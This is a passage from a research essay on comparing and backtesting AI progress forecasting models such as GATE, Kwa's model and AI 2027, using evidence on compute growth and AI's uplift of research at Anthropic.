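Published equations are not enough to reproduce a complicated model. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rebuild GATE and its website from the paper and the online documentation. GATE has more than 40 parameters, and its numerical search for the planner's best choices can be unstable.

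The copy ran and had a working interface, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's. In the copy, economic growth began at 5% to 6% a year with little automation, fell to 3% as automation increased, and returned to 5% to 6% around full automation. The original predicts explosive growth. A user who had never seen the original might have accepted the copy's result and, as the article points out, most economists would probably find its slower growth more plausible.

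The test used at most an hour of the researcher's time, and coding agents have improved a great deal since February 2026, so a new attempt would probably come closer. But people also make mistakes that go unnoticed, as the faulty averaging in the AI 2027 model showed, so every copy needs checking, whether a person or an agent writes it.

The best solution is to archive the developers' own code, along with the input files, the random seeds and the full output of each run. At the time of that test, Epoch AI had shared GATE's code with only a handful of collaborators. If developers can't release their code, they could publish perhaps ten reference cases, each with a full set of inputs and the resulting yearly outputs. The cases should include extreme values, since a rebuilt copy of the model could match the standard scenario by luck. Nobody should use a copy in the comparison until it reproduces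 every case.

The archive also needs a public list of known errors. CMIP has one, but fewer than a quarter of the groups in the sixth round used it, because reporting was voluntary and data managers had little time. CMIP's system for documenting models had a similar problem in the fifth round because it arrived late and was hard to use, and its maintainers filled in much of the information themselves afterwards. An AI comparison could avoid this by accepting results only with a completed description of the model.

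### An independent team

In CMIP, the modelling centres run their own models, which need supercomputers. AI forecasting models are small enough for outsiders to run, so a separate team could choose the input file, do runs two to four and write up the results. The developers would supply run one and check that the team has used their models properly. They need to be involved, as in the Energy Modeling Forum, because they know which combinations of settings make sense.

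Sarma and colleagues make a broader case for independent validation in their 2026 review for RAND. They argue that AI forecasting models, which influence investment and policy, deserve the kind of scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. Their proposals include:

- Independent researchers should replicate Cotra's model and similar ones, and test how sensitive the forecasts are to each parameter.
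- "Red teams" should look for conditions under which a leading forecast would fail.
- Someone should compile a single document that lists the assumptions of all the main models side by side.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would rule out an AI company as the organiser, although companies would still have to supply data on staff, compute and uplift. By the same reasoning, Epoch AI should not run the comparison alone, since it would be judging its own models. Sarma and colleagues suggest spreading this kind of work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it doesn't end when one institution loses interest or funding.

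### Which models could take part

Several existing models could join without major changes. The table lists what each would need.

| Model | Runs it could do first | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | One to three | A training requirement and software gains measured from the shared start date |
| Direct Approach | One to three | The same, plus several repeats of each run because its results vary slightly |
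| Full Takeoff Model | All four | A rule for turning yearly software progress into research inputs |
| AI Futures Model | One to three | Shared figures for one company's compute and staff, one agreed method for the training requirement, and a switch for AI's contribution |
| Kwa's model | All four | Shared compute and staff growth after 2029, and a cut-off before full automation |
| GATE | One and three | Its code or Epoch AI's help, for large samples and for fixed investment |
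| Jones and Tonetti | One | A final version, and a path for the automated share from another model |
| Acemoglu's formula | One | An automated share and a cost saving from another source |

The last two models don't use effective compute, so most of the shared file would be irrelevant to them. The organisers could take the yearly share of automated tasks from the Full Takeoff Model or GATE and enter it in these two models. They would first have to adjust for the models' different definitions of automation. This run would show how much the models' growth projections still differ when they use the same automation timeline.

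Linking the models in this way would prevent output from affecting how quickly automation proceeds, so the run would leave out the feedback that produces the fastest growth. The organisers should therefore present its results alongside the growth models' own results, not as a replacement for them.

A first round could be much smaller. Kwa's model, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE would cover timelines, takeoff and growth. The only shared inputs would be compute growth and initial software progress. GATE would need two versions of run two, one with the shared compute path and one without it.

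### How often to repeat it

For climate models, Hewitt and colleagues propose extending the historical input data every year and making new projections every five years. AI is moving too quickly for that schedule. The AI Futures Project's medians moved by more than a year between some of its 2026 updates, so the input file would need new data every few months and the full comparison would need to be run at least once a year.

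Each new round should include one run of every updated model on the old input file. CMIP's organisers added experiments of this kind to the sixth round so that a group could run one model with both the old and the new input data. For AI models, the extra run would show how much of the change in results comes from new evidence and how much from new equations. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update combined the two effects.

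Even a yearly exercise may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest timelines, events would overtake most of the forecasting infrastructure they propose. They recommend building it anyway, because building it unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than not having it when it was needed. This risk is a good reason to start with a comparison of three models on two shared inputs, which a small team could probably complete within weeks if Epoch AI helped to run GATE.

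## Checking the models against events

A forecast can be wrong because its inputs were wrong or because its equations were, so there are two ways to check a model against events. An input test compares each forecast input with what happened. An equation test enters the true inputs into the old model and compares the result with what happened. The equation test is better for choosing between models, but it is rarely possible yet because most of the models' outputs are future dates.

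### Which inputs were right

In 2023 Hadshar compared the inputs from Cotra and the tournament superforecasters with Epoch AI's estimates. The table adds the forecast growth in effective compute from Davidson's model.

| Input | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | Superforecasters: $35 million in 2024. Cotra: $1 billion in 2025 | About $60 million in 2023 |
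| FLOP per dollar | Superforecasters: 7 × 10^17 in 2024. Cotra: 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | Above both forecasts by 2023 |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | Superforecasters: 1.6 years. Cotra: 2 to 3.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Growth of effective compute | Davidson: 2.5-fold a year | About 12-fold a year |

The superforecasters made their predictions after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier year, but actual developments passed theirs sooner. Some superforecasters used outdated chip prices, so they predicted a future price above the price at the time.

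The result for chip prices depends on which costs the price includes. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2023, which is below both forecasts. Epoch AI's two figures probably count different costs, so a fair test has to use the forecaster's own definition of price.

The result of a check also depends on when it is made. In 2023, Cotra's $1 billion spending estimate looked far too high, and she had already become less confident in it. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on both spending and the price of compute. Their big mistake was putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Cotra had spent little time on that input and had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition.

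Over three years, effective compute grows 16-fold at Davidson's rate and about 1,700-fold at the later estimate. The difference is 2 orders of magnitude, half the gap between 20% and 100% automation in Davidson's best guess.

### Right inputs, old equations

The retrospective also says that the date Cotra forecast for transformative AI is twenty years too late. But transformative AI has not arrived, so this is a comparison with newer forecasts rather than with an event.

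The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model comes closer to testing the model's equations, because the forecaster replaced the old growth rate with a measured one. The forecaster also published a central scenario with dates that have already passed or soon will. In it, AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027.

Kwa's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026 provides a rough check on the scenario. With Davidson's elasticity, AI has to do at least 26% of the tasks to match the effect of 2.5 times the labour. If a researcher who works 2.5 times as fast is worth 6.25 ordinary researchers, the minimum is 46%. Both figures are well above the scenario's share of tasks for mid-2026, so its automation looks too slow even with better inputs.

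This doesn't show that Davidson's equations are wrong, because the scenario came from spreadsheets that left out most of the model's feedback and assumed slower growth from 2025. A proper test would run the full model with measured compute and staff up to late 2026.

### GATE's missing trillions

With its default settings, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with commitments such as Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, which is one-fiftieth the size and spread over several years.

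The planner invests so much now because reaching full automation sooner would be very valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that if it could do every task.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend less:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, or what it will cost to automate physical tasks.
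- They may expect governments to restrict AI or to tax unusually high profits.
- They may avoid unfamiliar risks, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another.
- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

GATE can partly test the first two reasons. Switching on the R&D wedge, which makes the planner undervalue research, hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty lowers that year's investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. That is still about 30 times the whole Stargate commitment. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause of the remaining gap.

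GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 looks just as unrealistic, but it isn't a separate failure, because the growth comes largely from modeled investment that didn't happen.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between GATE's investment and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They may be right, but the gap could also come from an error in the planner's choices, so actual spending can't test the model. A better test would set GATE's investment to actual levels for 2025 and 2026 and check whether the model reproduces the automation and economic growth of those years. If it did, the error would lie in the planner's choices, not the production function.

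### Scores for AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dated numerical predictions for its developers to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each prediction for pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as predicted. Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%.

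The score depends on how the graders average. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

A single score also mixes inputs with outputs. A critic writing in On Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. On those figures, the scenario's inputs were roughly right, but the mechanism behind its takeoff had barely appeared. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI company revenue, graded at 80% of its predicted level, had since exceeded that level.

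The uplift score was low partly because AI 2027 overestimated uplift in early 2025. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the graders explained that the scenario came out before a METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. By late 2025, the graders thought uplift had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year, so its growth barely showed when measured against the scenario.

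The result was very different in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the two assessments measure different things and METR's covers only one company.

The newer AI Futures Model's forecast was too slow, the opposite of the error found in the scenario's early score. Less than three months beforehand, even the model's fastest version gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's figures imply. Outdated inputs could explain some of this error, because the model's compute and staff projections dated from December 2025 and Halstead had since come to expect more spending. But METR does not think that training compute caused the acceleration, so updating those figures would probably not have corrected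 the forecast.

Other forecasters also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Todd's own extrapolations from March 2025 were also too slow.

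### Why backtesting is hard

To backtest a model, a researcher starts it at a past date and checks whether it reproduces what happened next. In his note for METR, Kwa said he wanted to do this for his own model but doubted it was feasible. His model is mainly about AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

Suppose that AI did 5% of research tasks in 2024 and that software would have improved threefold that year without it. A model with no feedback predicts improvement by a factor of 3. Kwa's equation gives 3.03 with α at 0.2, near the middle of its range. A model in which research speeds up in full proportion to effective labour gives 3.17. The measured rate for language models has a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3, which is too wide to distinguish the three predictions.

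The signal in recent data is stronger but has more possible explanations. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two separate straight lines fit those three best. That pattern suggests a one-time change in methods, whereas feedback should make the trend keep getting steeper.

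Measures can also become less reliable as AI improves, and models based on time horizons are losing their data just as AI's contribution becomes large enough to measure. In a January 2026 forecast on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the AI could sometimes do 14 of them.

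#### The change in uplift from 2025 to 2026

Kwa argued against the longest timelines with a calculation based on the rise in uplift during 2025. The same calculation works as a shorter backtest, which a model with a shallow automation curve would fail.

The slope depends on two uncertain uplift figures. Kwa's educated guess was that the uplift in early 2026 was equivalent to multiplying the workforce by 1.4 to 2.5. The table assumes that AI did 20% of the work at the start of 2025, which is Kwa's upper limit, and that the odds of AI being able to do a task grow by the same factor every year.

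| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share of work AI does | Growth in the odds over 2025 | AI does 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 1.6-fold | 2037 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 2.4-fold | late 2031 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 6-fold | 2028 |

The starting point matters just as much. If AI did only 10% of the work at the start of 2025, the date in the middle row moves from late 2031 to early 2029.

The surveys and experiments are too weak to determine the slope, which supports the objection from one of the AI Futures Model's developers that nobody knows enough about uplift. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's formula cannot represent AI that slows people down.

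Kwa accepted that better data were needed. His proposal can't yet give a precise date, but it makes the very shallow curves harder to defend. Even a modest uplift at the start of 2026 requires a noticeable slope, unless AI was already doing much of the work a year earlier.

### The latest evidence on uplift

Anthropic has published more about AI's effect on its own research than most developers, though the figures are hard to compare.

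| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | AI is "well short of" doubling the pace of progress |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Just below 2, possibly more |
| September | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
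| November | METR | Overall progress about 2 times as fast, perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI |
| November | Anthropic's stock market filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the difference between the two August versions. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

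The filing's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

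METR's assessment is the best evidence in the table because outsiders had access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Their estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. They thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the original acceleration in late 2025.

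Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of METR's key evidence. The public data are more ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the data from released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the trend. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less convincing. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

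Anthropic's code output gives a separate indication. Output per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI writes longer code than people do, which could inflate all three figures. But AI was already writing most of the code at the start of these three quarters, so the extra length explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times. One reader of Kwa's analysis suggested measuring the padding by having AI delete every useless line from samples of human and AI code.

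Staff surveys deserve less weight. When Anthropic used one in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people judge such effects badly.

#### What the evidence does to the equations

METR's estimate allows a rough test of the equations in Kwa's model. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculated, software must improve about 2.1 times as fast as it would without AI. With parameters near the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI does about 56% of research tasks by November 2026 and makes software progress only 1.2 times as fast. Setting every relevant parameter to its most favourable value raises the software speedup to about 1.8 times, which is still too low.

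Either AI does more of the research, or labour matters more relative to compute, than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, software would have to improve only about 1.4 times as fast, which Kwa's equations can produce. The test therefore counts against his central case but doesn't rule out the model.

GATE fits the same evidence less well. In GATE, returns to research spending diminish so quickly that doubling the growth rate of software would take about 150 times as much spending.

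### Observations that would separate the models

To find out whether uplift drives software progress, researchers need to measure both at several dates. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while feedback should keep raising it as uplift grows. METR's estimate of the acceleration is lower when it includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks. Uplift figures from other companies would also help, by showing whether those companies get less help from AI than Anthropic does.

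A slowdown in compute growth would test another part of the equations, how much software progress depends on compute. In Kwa's model, if compute, staff and automation all stopped growing, software's growth rate would halve in about a year because ideas get harder to find. Forethought argues that AI systems able to do all AI development could instead produce dramatically better ones within months on a fixed amount of compute. Kwa doesn't expect compute growth to slow until after 2029, but a company could run a smaller test sooner by giving two similar teams the same AI tools and different amounts of compute.

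Measuring how much automation increases with each tenfold increase in effective compute (one OOM) requires a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic could publish its ratings for the 378 categories of work it already tracks, together with the effective compute of each new model. In Kwa's model, each OOM multiplies the odds that AI can do a task by 1.7 to 4.6. If the observed factor fell outside that range, Kwa would have to change the range or the shape of the curve.

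Economic growth is the slowest test of the models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration occurred only because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, became a larger share of the total. World output distinguishes GATE from the weak-link models better, but researchers would also have to track adoption. If AI could do 30% of tasks and growth stayed at 3%, the cause could be weak links or firms not yet using AI.

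The table gives each model's predictions. A dash means that the model makes none.

| Model | Does software progress speed up as uplift rises? | Does it slow when compute growth slows? | How does automation rise with effective compute? | Does output growth respond before full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Direct Approach | No, it follows a fixed trend up to a limit | No, the trends are separate | All at once, at a single threshold | – |
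| Full Takeoff Model | Yes, until experiment compute limits it | Yes, especially once AI labour is plentiful | From 20% to 100% over about 4 OOM | Yes, and the extra output funds more AI |
| AI Futures Model | Yes, modestly from coding and more from research taste | Yes, unless research taste improves fast enough to compensate | Along an S-curve that reaches all coding tasks at a finite level | – |
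| Kwa's model | Yes, but doubling effective labour adds only 7% to 27% | Yes, gradually | From 20% to 99% over 4 to 11 OOM | – |
| GATE | Only through research spending, by about 10% per doubling | Only if research spending also slows | From 20% to 100% over a gap the user chooses | Yes, to over 20% a year at 30% automation, or 12% at 40% with all three add-ons |
| Jones and Tonetti | – | – | No link to compute: automation follows from better machines | Slightly in the cautious calibration (2.5% a year by 2075), strongly in the fast one (6.1% in 2030) |
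| Acemoglu's formula | – | – | No link to compute: the forecaster enters the share | Barely, with productivity up 0.66% over ten years |
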